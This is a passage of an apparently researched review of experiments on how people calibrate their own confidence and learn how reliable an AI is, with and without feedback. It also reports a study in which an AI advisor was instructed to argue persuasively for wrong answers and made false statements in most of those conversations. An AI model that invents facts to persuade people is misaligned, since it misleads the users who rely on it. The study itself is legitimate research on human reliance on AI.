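In the most intensive training study, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments each on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. After each session, they received their calibration graph and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for 5 to 10 minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and later rounds added little. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern.

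People seem to have learned one fact about themselves, such as "I am right less often than I think", and applied it from then on. If repetition were responsible, the improvement would probably have continued from session to session. The timing doesn't completely rule out practice, because participants had also answered 200 questions by the time they improved. But practice is a less likely explanation, because the students in Stone and Opel's unrelated-task group had made 100 judgments and stayed about as overconfident as before.

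The improvement in calibration from training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. Pulford and Colman also note that the participants were 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, so it is unclear how typical they were. In a separate 1988 study, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod gave some participants a detailed statistical breakdown of their performance over four weeks and found no significant improvement in calibration. Measured resolution improved, but Stone and Opel suspect that this was an artefact, because using more confidence levels raises measured resolution even if a person has not become better at recognising their errors.

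Feedback on only a few questions can also reduce confidence. Arkes, Christensen and colleagues (1987) asked people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half of them the correct answers. On the next 30 questions, participants who had received no feedback were overconfident, while those who had were, if anything, slightly underconfident. Five answers are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, so the feedback seems to have surprised people into general caution. According to Pulford and Colman, participants who already knew they were doing badly changed their confidence less.

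Outcome feedback without such a surprise has had mixed effects. Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that it increased overconfidence on a vocabulary test, presumably because participants thought they were doing better than they were. Petrusic and Baranski (1997) found that it improved calibration when a task was difficult but not when it was easy, whereas in their 1994 experiment the only improvement was in resolution on difficult comparisons. Stone and Opel conclude that feedback reduces overconfidence to the extent that it gives people an accurate impression of how they are performing.

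### Are the people who perform better also more confident?

An organisation might not need every reviewer to be well calibrated if its more confident reviewers were reliably more accurate. Two randomised experiments tested whether feedback produces this relationship.

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments with a total of 518 adults recruited online. In the first, 443 people each completed 330 trials. In each trial, they saw a grid of Xs and Os for half a second, judged which letter was more common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half the participants learned after each trial whether they had been right.

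Among people who practiced without feedback, average confidence was unrelated to performance (r = 0.006), even after 330 attempts. The correlation was still weak with feedback (r = 0.27), but the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Haddara and Rahnev describe this as better confidence calibration, but it is not calibration in the strict sense, because a rating of 3 out of 4 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. Everyone in the feedback group could have been overconfident by the same amount without affecting the correlation.

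Feedback did not change resolution. Haddara and Rahnev measured resolution with meta-d′, and the two groups scored about the same (1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without). To look for a slower effect, they ran a second experiment in which 75 people completed 3,500 trials over seven days, and they analysed the data from 60 of them. Both groups improved at the task at a similar rate, and feedback again made no detectable difference to resolution. This experiment was too small to test for changes in average confidence, so the finding that feedback reduces bias comes only from the first experiment.

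The benefit also disappeared when the task changed. Everyone in the first experiment then judged whether a grid contained more red or blue circles, without feedback. Among the people who had received feedback on the letter task, confidence on the colour task was unrelated to performance (r = 0.002). If reviewers are similar, feedback on their reviews of summaries may not improve their confidence judgments when they switch to reviewing code.

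Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) used a similar measure in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, an experiment with 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible diagnoses for each. One group received no feedback, one learned whether each diagnosis was correct, and one also learned the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

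| On the 10 new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Right or wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Mean confidence (0–10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every point lies on the line. The feedback groups had a higher R², but this is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems, because a group in which every intern was overconfident by exactly 30 points would have an R² of 1. The differences are also small for groups of about 40. If each point represents one intern, a standard test comparing the first and last groups gives a z-value of about 1.1, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance.

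If a confidence of 5.7 out of 10 means 57%, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about 8 percentage points on average after 20 practice cases, and the two feedback groups were slightly underconfident. However, the feedback groups were more confident than the interns without feedback. Their overconfidence disappeared because they had become better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy. On difficult cases, R² was 0.02 or below in all three groups, although the test included only two such cases.

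### Feedback sometimes makes no difference

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues asked 69 general practice residents to diagnose 12 written cases. After each case, 34 of the residents saw the correct diagnosis and compared it with their own, and the other 35 did not. Both groups got a little over 40% of the diagnoses right and were overconfident. On a scale from 0 (no overconfidence) to 1 (complete overconfidence), the group with feedback averaged 0.15 and the group without it 0.22, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence error, counting over- and underconfidence alike, was slightly larger with feedback (0.46 against 0.42), though this could be chance too.

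A later analysis of the same data suggests that feedback lowered residents' confidence mainly when their diagnosis was right. In those cases, residents with feedback rated their confidence at 5.9 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those without, and were significantly more underconfident. When the diagnosis was wrong, the ratings were 5.1 with feedback and 5.3 without. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious about everything. The 12 conditions were unrelated, so residents who learned they had missed a case of heart failure could infer little about whether they had recognised rosacea.

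Kuhn and colleagues had expected feedback to help because an earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that it improved calibration on easier cases. When nearly every diagnosis is correct, a doctor can become well calibrated just by always reporting high confidence, but this stops working when the cases become harder.

Pulford and Colman also found no significant effect of feedback, but in their study overconfidence on hard questions fell with or without it. They asked 150 students 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, such as which flavour Grand Marnier has. Each student got only easy, only medium or only hard questions, and half heard the answer after each one. On hard questions, average overconfidence over the four successive blocks of five questions was 13, 18, 0 and −1 points, with much the same pattern whether or not students heard the answers.

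Pulford and Colman's explanation is that students could tell how badly they were doing. Someone who doesn't know what flavour Grand Marnier is can tell without feedback that their guess is probably wrong. After ten such questions, they expect to do badly on the eleventh.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The paper does not report varying the order of the questions, so the last ten may have been ones on which students were less prone to overconfidence. With five questions in a block, one or two misleading ones can shift the average considerably. Overconfidence also rose in the second block before vanishing in the third, which is odd if self-monitoring gradually reduced it. Students who got medium or easy questions stayed underconfident, with or without feedback.

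### Improvement without feedback

The best evidence that people can improve without feedback comes from research on memory. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) studied how people decide whether to set a reminder or rely on memory. Participants dragged numbered circles off the screen in order. Some circles briefly appeared in a colour that showed which side to drag them to, and participants had to remember the side until that circle's turn or set a reminder.

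In the first experiment, 164 people completed five practice trials from memory. Half of them predicted their score before each trial and learned their actual score afterwards. Everyone then estimated how accurate their unaided memory would be, completed 16 trials of the main task, and gave a second estimate. A second experiment with 416 people added two groups to separate the effect of making predictions from that of feedback.

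| | Confidence minus accuracy, first → second estimate | Average error in either direction, first → second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Practice only | −17.9 → −6.4 | 26.1 → 16.2 |
| Predictions and full feedback | −11.1 → −6.1 | 16.4 → 11.4 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Practice only | −5.5 → −2.0 | 25.4 → 22.1 |
| Predictions, no feedback | −13.1 → −3.6 | 28.2 → 18.8 |
| Predictions and actual scores | −9.5 → −8.6 | 17.5 → 16.4 |
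| Predictions and full feedback | −11.6 → −10.4 | 19.4 → 16.7 |

In the first experiment, people who got no feedback began 17.9 points underconfident and ended 6.4 points underconfident, about the same as the feedback group. But over- and underconfidence can cancel out in an average, so the last column ignores the direction of each person's error. By that measure, the practice-only group finished the main task with an error of 16.2 points, a level the other group had already reached after five trials with feedback. The feedback group's error fell further and stayed lower than the practice-only group's.

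People in the practice-only group seem to have learned something about their own memory. The correlation between a person's confidence and their accuracy, calculated from the published standard deviations, rose from about 0.3 to about 0.65. Underconfident people could have improved just by becoming more confident in general, but that would have left the correlation unchanged.

This result is less impressive for two reasons. Participants gave their second estimate after the trials that Ngai and Gilbert used to measure accuracy, so they were describing a performance they had just experienced, whereas their first estimate was a prediction. The practice-only group in the second experiment also improved much less, with the same correlation rising only from about 0.1 to about 0.25. The group that made predictions without feedback improved more, and by the end it judged its own performance slightly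 but significantly more accurately than the practice-only group did. Regularly stating one's confidence may therefore help even when nobody checks it, but Ngai and Gilbert want to see this replicated first, because predictions had made no difference at the first estimate.

Participants gave one estimate for the whole task rather than one for each item, so the study cannot show whether resolution changed. Adam and Vogel (2018), in *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, have data on both calibration and resolution. Their participants saw six coloured squares for a quarter of a second and then reported the colour of each, clicking one mouse button if they were confident and the other if they felt they were guessing. Forty-eight people practised this for six one-hour sessions, with a test before and after. During practice, 25 of them earned points for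 accuracy and were shown after each trial how many squares they had got right.

One measure, similar to resolution, was the correlation across trials between the number of squares a person felt confident about and the number they got right. This correlation improved over the sessions in both groups, and there was no sign that feedback changed the rate of improvement. The group without feedback scored higher on this measure in all six practice sessions, but the difference was no longer significant in the final test, where nobody received feedback. Adam and Vogel suggest that people watching their score may have paid less attention to their own sense of whether they were guessing.

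The other measure, the gap between the number of confident answers and the number of correct answers on each trial, is closer to calibration. It also improved, but only between the first test and the first practice session. Five more hours of practice made no detectable difference. Two other groups took the same tests in the laboratory but did crossword puzzles or nothing in between. They improved on this measure too, and Adam and Vogel could not detect a difference between their improvement and that of the people who had practised. The comparison is uncertain because the groups differed at the outset, but it gives no reason to think that the practice improved calibration.

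Other research supports the general finding. Ngai and Gilbert describe a study by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people's estimates of their own scores improved over time with or without feedback. Feedback improved calibration in only one of the four kinds of cognitive task tested. In an experiment by Adams and Adams (1961), people who were trying to learn some material became less overconfident over 16 rounds without being told their results. People who saw the material without trying to learn it did not improve. Pulford and Colman point out that the learners presumably saw the same material in each round, so they could discover their own mistakes.

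### Can people tell when they have failed?

Many of these results make sense if people can sense their mistakes on some tasks but not on others. Someone who has to report the colour of a square and can't remember it knows that they are guessing, as does someone who can't think of any answer to a trivia question. Practice on such tasks gives people a rough count of how often they fail. But a student who assigns a Renaissance painting to the wrong period usually doesn't sense the mistake, because the wrong period seemed right, and neither does an intern who sees a tumour in a healthy lung. Practice on these tasks doesn't show people how often they fail, because all their judgments seemed fine.

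In most tasks, people notice some of their failures and miss others. In earlier work, Adam and Vogel found that people noticed only about 30% of the trials on which their memory had failed badly. Similarly, reviewers of AI outputs know their verdict is unreliable when they can't follow a proof or run out of time to check a long piece of code, but not when they accept a fluent summary with an invented date. If this explanation is right, practice should teach reviewers how often they are unable to check an output properly, but not how many errors they fail to notice.

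Having some sense of when you are wrong is not always enough for good calibration. Haddara and Rahnev's participants gave higher confidence ratings when they were right than when they were wrong, with or without feedback. Yet without feedback, their average confidence was unrelated to how well they performed. A person can feel less sure about one verdict than another without knowing whether that means 80% or 60% confidence. The lack of a relationship may be partly due to the four-point scale, which people can interpret in different ways.

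The explanation was also partly formed after the results were known. The experiments differed in participants, measures and difficulty as well as in how noticeable failures were, and none varied only how noticeable failures were. A good test would give the same people two versions of a task, one where their mistakes are obvious to them and one where they are not, and compare their calibration after equal practice.

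People who adjust also tend to do so early. Adam and Vogel's participants closed the gap between confidence and accuracy by the first practice session, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's got almost all of their improvement from the first round of feedback. People have to guess how hard an unfamiliar task will be, and a short try can correct a bad guess. After that, they learn little from more practice of the same kind. A new reviewer may therefore become noticeably better calibrated in the first few days, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate of improvement over the following months. These experiments lasted at most 11 sessions, so they are not evidence about the effects of years of professional experience.

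People may also misjudge how much they have adjusted. In their second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert asked participants to recall their first estimate. All four groups tended to remember it as closer to their actual performance than it had been. A reviewer who relies on memory may likewise conclude that their confidence was about right all along. Recording confidence with each verdict would prevent this.

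The effect of practice also depends on whether people start out underconfident or overconfident. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, the practice-only group's average confidence rose by about 11 points, which removed most of its underconfidence. The same rise in Stone and Opel's students would have increased their overconfidence on hard slides from 19 points to 30. Practice often makes people feel more capable, as it did in the baseball experiment, but this improves calibration only if they were underestimating themselves. The reports of improvement without feedback come partly from tasks where people underestimated themselves, so those reports are weak evidence about reviewers who start out overconfident.

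Confidence can also fall without feedback. Arkes and colleagues found that people became less overconfident when they expected to discuss their answers with peers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reduced overconfidence by having people write down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. An employer could introduce either practice without knowing any correct answers. Both would help overconfident reviewers but could make underconfident ones even less confident, and the employer cannot tell which kind it has without checking some verdicts against known answers.

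## Do people learn how reliable an AI is when they are never told which answers were right?

People rarely learn from practice alone how often they miss errors. A reviewer might still learn that an AI is usually right, or that it often gets dates wrong. If these impressions were correct, the reviewer could trust the AI where it is strong and check it more carefully where it is weak, even without knowing their own accuracy.

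In recent experiments, people who were never told which answers were right mostly failed to learn how reliable an AI was. They relied about as much on an AI that had always been wrong as on one that had always been right. They noticed some of the inaccurate AI's false claims, but this did not make them rely on it less afterwards.

### Five conversations with an AI assistant

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that the students got 49% right.

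Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's randomly assigned group. The student had answered all four of these questions confidently but had got only two right. In every group, the advisor agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge how reliable it was by how often it agreed with them.

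In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. It was right for about half the students, regardless of its record. Jones and colleagues measured reliance as the share of students who switched to its answer.

Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 other students did the same task without learning any answers. The two experiments took place at different times, so a difference in results might have come from differences between the students. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with 420 students and assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had conversations as before, while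 the others saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer.

| Share who switched to the assistant's answer in round five | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
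| Experiment 3, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

Students relied much more on an assistant that had been right when they received feedback, but its record made no detectable difference when they did not. The second experiment alone would be weak evidence for the lack of a difference without feedback, because nearly everyone switched, which left little room for one to appear. The third experiment does not have this problem, but its groups were small. It had 97 students in conversations without feedback, so by a rough calculation the assistant with the perfect record could still have had a true advantage of up to about 10 points there, compared with 46 points with feedback.

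The hints are closer than the conversations to what many reviewers see, since a reviewer usually gets a finished output and does not debate it with the AI. The hints were less persuasive, but feedback had a similar effect.

Reliance was also high from the start. In the second experiment, it did not change systematically over the five conversations. In a fourth experiment, everyone got feedback and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. If this holds for reviewers, those who never see such evidence will tend to keep their initial level of trust.

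Feedback did not help students recognise when a usually reliable assistant was wrong. In the third experiment, it lowered reliance on the assistant that had always been wrong from 48% to 21%, but raised reliance on the one that had always been right from 38% to 67%. Both were arguing for a wrong answer by then, so more students gave up a correct answer when feedback had confirmed the second assistant's perfect record. Following an adviser with such a record is reasonable, but the record shows only how often an AI is right and cannot be used to identify which of its outputs are wrong.

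### Students noticed false claims without distrusting the assistant

The students could sometimes detect falsehoods without help. In the first conversation, the assistant had no track record, so any difference in how often it persuaded students must come from what it was arguing. Across the first two experiments, 84% of students who disagreed with it switched when it argued for the truth, and 57% switched when it argued for a falsehood.

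The truth's persuasive advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 17 points for people who began 90% confident and about 1 point for those who began 50% confident. That would explain why the advantage disappeared in the fifth round of the first two experiments, when students discussed the question they had been least sure about. The advantage also required a conversation, since one-line hints were no more persuasive when true (25%) than when false (32%), presumably because they contained no reasoning to find fault with. In the third experiment, the advantage was too small to detect in the first conversation and grew over the next three, so its size is uncertain.

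During the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Students with the always-wrong assistant were therefore rejecting many false claims, yet in the fifth conversation 89% of them adopted the assistant's answer.

Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This caution made some sense. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a student who blamed the assistant for every disagreement would often have been mistaken.

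Students without feedback did show some awareness of the assistant's record when asked directly. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how often it had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the assistant that was always right 3.0 and both of the others 4.0, while students with feedback had given 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Students without feedback could therefore tell that the worse assistants were less accurate, but not that one erred twice as often as the other. This result did not fully replicate in the third experiment, where ratings of how often the assistant erred followed its record only among students with feedback. Students who had conversations without feedback did, however, rate the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive.

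Earlier experiments on human advisers by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people can sometimes learn how good an adviser is without feedback. They learned this partly from cues, such as agreement, that Jones and colleagues removed or weakened.

### How far the result applies to reviewers

The experiments are an imperfect guide to professional review, partly because the assistant was trying to persuade people and was explicitly allowed to invent facts. When arguing for a falsehood, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. Most errors by an ordinary AI are not attempts to mislead. They may be easier to catch because nobody is defending them, or harder because nothing about the output seems suspicious.

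The participants in the three experiments on the absence of feedback were undergraduates who were not paid for correct answers. Professional reviewers know more and have more at stake. But knowledge may help less than expected, since people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these ratings were "advanced", though, so this is weak evidence about real experts.

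Jones and colleagues measured how much people relied on an AI, but did not test whether repeated exposure to it makes people's confidence in their own verdicts more or less accurate.

Five short conversations may also be too few to learn from. Those in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Jones and colleagues say that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have quite different effects.

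### Does it help to have many more rounds?

An experiment with 160 rounds gives some reason to doubt that more exposure would be enough. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to advice when they don't know the process that produces it (the "data-generating process", or DGP). They used the same 160 photographs as Caplin and colleagues. In each round, participants stated the probability that the person in the photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could revise their answer. Participants never learned anyone's true age.

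Of the 377 participants, 188 received information about the AI, including that it was right about 76% of the time. The other 189 received none.

Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of photographs, and their revised answers for 66.2%. The AI was right on 76.3%, and it beat the revised answers of 91% of participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Their accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds, and neither did the amount by which they moved their answers towards the AI's recommendation. (The test for a trend in the accuracy of revised answers came close to significance, at p = 0.057.)

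At the end, Kovach and colleagues asked how often the AI had been right:

| | Actual | Average estimate, informed | Average estimate, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.3% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| When it recommended "over 21" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| When it recommended "under 21" | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

The uninformed participants underestimated the AI by 9 points on average. Individual errors were large and went in both directions, with a typical participant's estimate off by 18.4 points. Participants also thought the AI was more reliable when it said "over 21" than when it said "under 21", but the reverse was true.

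Telling people how accurate the AI was helped only a little. Participants who had read the correct figure still misestimated it by 13.8 points on average, and they revised their answers in much the same way as everyone else. An employer who tells reviewers that a system is 76% accurate should not assume they will remember the figure or act on it.

These participants relied on the AI too little, whereas many of Jones and colleagues' students relied on it too much. Without feedback, neither group corrected its mistake. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and Kovach and colleagues had no group that received feedback. Their experiment therefore can't show how much feedback would have helped. Kovach and colleagues also asked about the AI's accuracy only at the end, when participants may have been tired or guessing, and didn't reward correct estimates.

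### What people can learn from immediate feedback

People can learn an AI's habits quickly when they see the outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers gave 200 people 50 trials of predicting, from an AI's stated confidence, whether it had correctly judged which colour of moving dot was more common. The AI was always right half the time, but what its confidence meant varied between four randomly assigned groups:

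| AI's stated confidence | Correct predictions, trials 1–10 | Correct predictions, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

At first, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted 19%, while recognising more of its right answers. They had learned to treat its confidence as exaggerated. Reversed confidence was harder to learn: 44% of that group still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups.

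Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. Participants convert the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the probability that it is right:

log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the error, *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong.

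On average, participants began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so when the AI reports 60% confidence, they estimate a 71% chance that it is right. In the overconfident group, the AI was almost always wrong when it reported 60%. If it is wrong this time, the error is 0 − 0.71 = −0.71. If the person corrects by a fifth of the error (an illustrative rate), *b* falls to 0.46 and *w* to 0.63, and their estimate the next time the AI reports 60% is 67%. After enough such errors, they stop believing the AI when it reports 60%.

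The same rule suggests why exposure without feedback may teach so little. If nobody reveals the outcome, the person has no value for *g*. If they use their own estimate, *v*, in its place, the error is *v* − *v* = 0 and their beliefs don't change. If they use their own verdict on each answer, they learn only how often the AI agrees with them.

This argument depends on the model, because Li and Steyvers had no group without feedback. Their task was also unusually easy to learn. They set the AI's confidence so that someone who knew the pattern could predict 97% of the time whether the AI was correct, and participants could concentrate on a single number. A reviewer of summaries or code has to work out which features of an output are associated with errors.

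### Can an AI teach people to be less overconfident?

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, by Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, is the best recent evidence that exposure to an AI can improve people's calibration on their own judgments. It might seem to show that they don't need ground truth for this. But the participants, who were estimating the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, did see correct answers during the experiment, which had three phases:

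- In phase 1, they judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one.
- In phase 2, they judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction instead of the true answer.
- In phase 3, they judged 180 cells without answers, AI predictions or any other feedback.

After every 50 judgments in the first two phases, participants also saw a summary of their performance, given as the chance of a bonus that their Brier score would have earned. They knew that the AI was about 94% accurate, so its predictions in phase 2 were close to an answer key.

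Three groups of 100 people saw the same AI predictions in different forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, which were therefore close to 0% or 100% for most cells. The third saw only the words "Blast" (the cancerous type) or "Non-Blast".

| AI display in phase 2 | Average calibration gap, phase 1 | Average calibration gap, phase 3 |
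|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 20.6 points | 15.9 points |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 20.8 points | 21.6 points |
| Category only | 21.4 points | 21.5 points |

The calibration gap here is the average distance between the probabilities people stated and the share of cells that were cancerous at those probabilities. It shrank only in the group that saw cautious probabilities. The calibration term of the Brier score also improved only in that group.

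Hegeman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the display suited the learners. All three groups gave extreme answers at first, with almost half at 10% or below or at 90% or above. The well-calibrated AI gave such answers for more than 80% of cells, so it offered novices no example of caution. The cautious AI's certainty was closer to what the novices' own accuracy justified, and their certainty moved towards it. According to the fitted calibration curve for that group, cells that participants gave a 90% chance of being cancerous were cancerous about 68% of the time in phase 1 and 76% in phase 3.

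Participants had therefore improved but were still overconfident. If they had started out underconfident, the same general shift towards caution might well have worsened their calibration. Hegeman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence drifted towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with. This drift worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident.

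The other two groups may be more relevant to ordinary review. They saw 100 correct answers and then 100 predictions from a highly accurate AI. Their accuracy rose by about 3 points, so they had learned something about the cells, but their calibration did not improve.

To use such a display, an employer would still have to check some verdicts to find out whether its reviewers are overconfident. The participants were all novices working in a single session, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts or whether experts would show it.

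### What researchers have not tested

Few studies of people working with AI were designed to test whether feedback matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 studies gave any participants outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues makes this comparison.

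Berger and colleagues found that people and AI tended to perform better together in studies with feedback. They measured joint performance relative to whichever of the two was better alone. It was 0.34 standard deviations higher in studies with feedback than in those without, with a plausible range from just below zero (−0.01) to 0.69. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. Combinations with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Those with both did 0.30 better, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations mainly help people who can check them against outcomes. However, studies that give feedback may differ from other studies in many ways, and the analysis measured joint performance rather than how accurately people judged the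 AI's reliability.

Newer experiments with repeated trials often give every participant feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for example, reanalyses data from 240 people who used an AI for 30 trials across three tasks and saw after each trial whether the AI had been correct. Such data can show how people respond to feedback, but not what they would have learned without it.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. It also points out that long-term studies of this kind have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason independently.

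No published experiment appears to have followed expert reviewers of AI outputs for weeks or months while varying whether they learned which of their verdicts were right. The experiments by Jones, Kovach, Li and Hegeman and their colleagues each lasted one session, and none included professional reviewers.

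## What do reviewers go by when they cannot see the truth?

Reviewers who never see correct answers still form opinions about an AI and about their own skill. They may go by how often the AI agrees with them, by how an output is written, or by the occasional error they can prove, such as a contradiction. Each signal tracks accuracy in some conditions and misleads in others, and reviewers often can't tell which case they are in.

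### Agreement, weighted by confidence

Suppose a reviewer is certain that an event took place in 2019, and an AI's summary dates it to 2021. The reviewer will conclude that the summary is wrong. If they only vaguely remember 2019, the disagreement is much weaker evidence against the AI. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) calls this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and proposes that people use it to learn how good an adviser is when they get no feedback.

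An earlier version of the paper, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), expresses the idea as a calculation. Someone who is 80% sure of a yes-or-no verdict should give an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right. By the same reasoning, an adviser who agrees has an 80% chance. In the paper's computer simulations, the person then updates their trust in the adviser:

new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (estimated chance that the adviser was right − old trust)

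When reviewers get feedback, the adviser's actual result replaces the estimate. This approach is much like Li and Steyvers' learning model, except that it uses people's confidence in their own verdicts when outcomes are missing.

For example, two AIs start with a trust of 0.50. Each agrees with the reviewer once and disagrees once:

| | Reviewer 95% sure | Trust afterwards | Reviewer 55% sure | Trust afterwards |
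|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Agrees | 0.545 | Disagrees | 0.536 |
| Second AI | Disagrees | 0.455 | Agrees | 0.465 |

Someone who only counted agreements would rate the two AIs equally. The heuristic favours the first because it agreed when the reviewer was surer.

Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with the reviewer is sensible if the two make independent errors. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will then agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of items and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Agreement ranks the two advisers correctly but understates their accuracy. It can never show that an adviser is better than the reviewer, because even a perfect adviser would agree with this reviewer only 70% of the time.

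Reviewers can judge an adviser better by how often it agrees with their most confident verdicts. If the reviewer is right on 99% of those verdicts, the 80% accurate adviser will agree with 79% of them. The reviewer can then discover that the adviser is more accurate than they are. But this requires good resolution, meaning that the reviewer's confident verdicts are more accurate than their other verdicts. Otherwise, weighting by confidence adds nothing.

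### What happens when errors are correlated

Pescetelli and Yeung first tested people with advisers whose errors were independent of their own. Forty-six participants judged which of two boxes, visible for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. After each judgment, participants heard the recorded opinion of one of four virtual advisers and gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said "I'm sure", while the other was no more accurate when she said it than when she didn't. Only half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

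In Pescetelli and Yeung's study, accurate advisers and well-calibrated ones influenced people's answers more, whether or not participants received feedback. The study detected no effect of feedback on how well participants told the advisers apart. Participants without feedback also tended to rate the better advisers more favourably, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

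This experiment is evidence that people can learn about an adviser without feedback on individual judgments. However, it had only 23 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. The no-feedback group also knew more than many reviewers do, because after each block of trials they saw what percentage of their final answers had been right.

In the second experiment, also with 46 people, the advisers' answers were no longer independent of the participants' answers. The researchers controlled how often each adviser agreed with participants when the participants were right and when they were wrong, which let them vary agreement and accuracy separately. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the design, show what an ideal participant would have concluded from the advice.

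| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Chance participant is right if she agrees | Chance participant is right if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% | 6.5 in 7 | 1.5 in 3 | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% | 5.5 in 7 | 0.5 in 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% | 5.5 in 7 | 2.5 in 3 | 69% | 75% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% | 4.5 in 7 | 1.5 in 3 | 75% | 63% |

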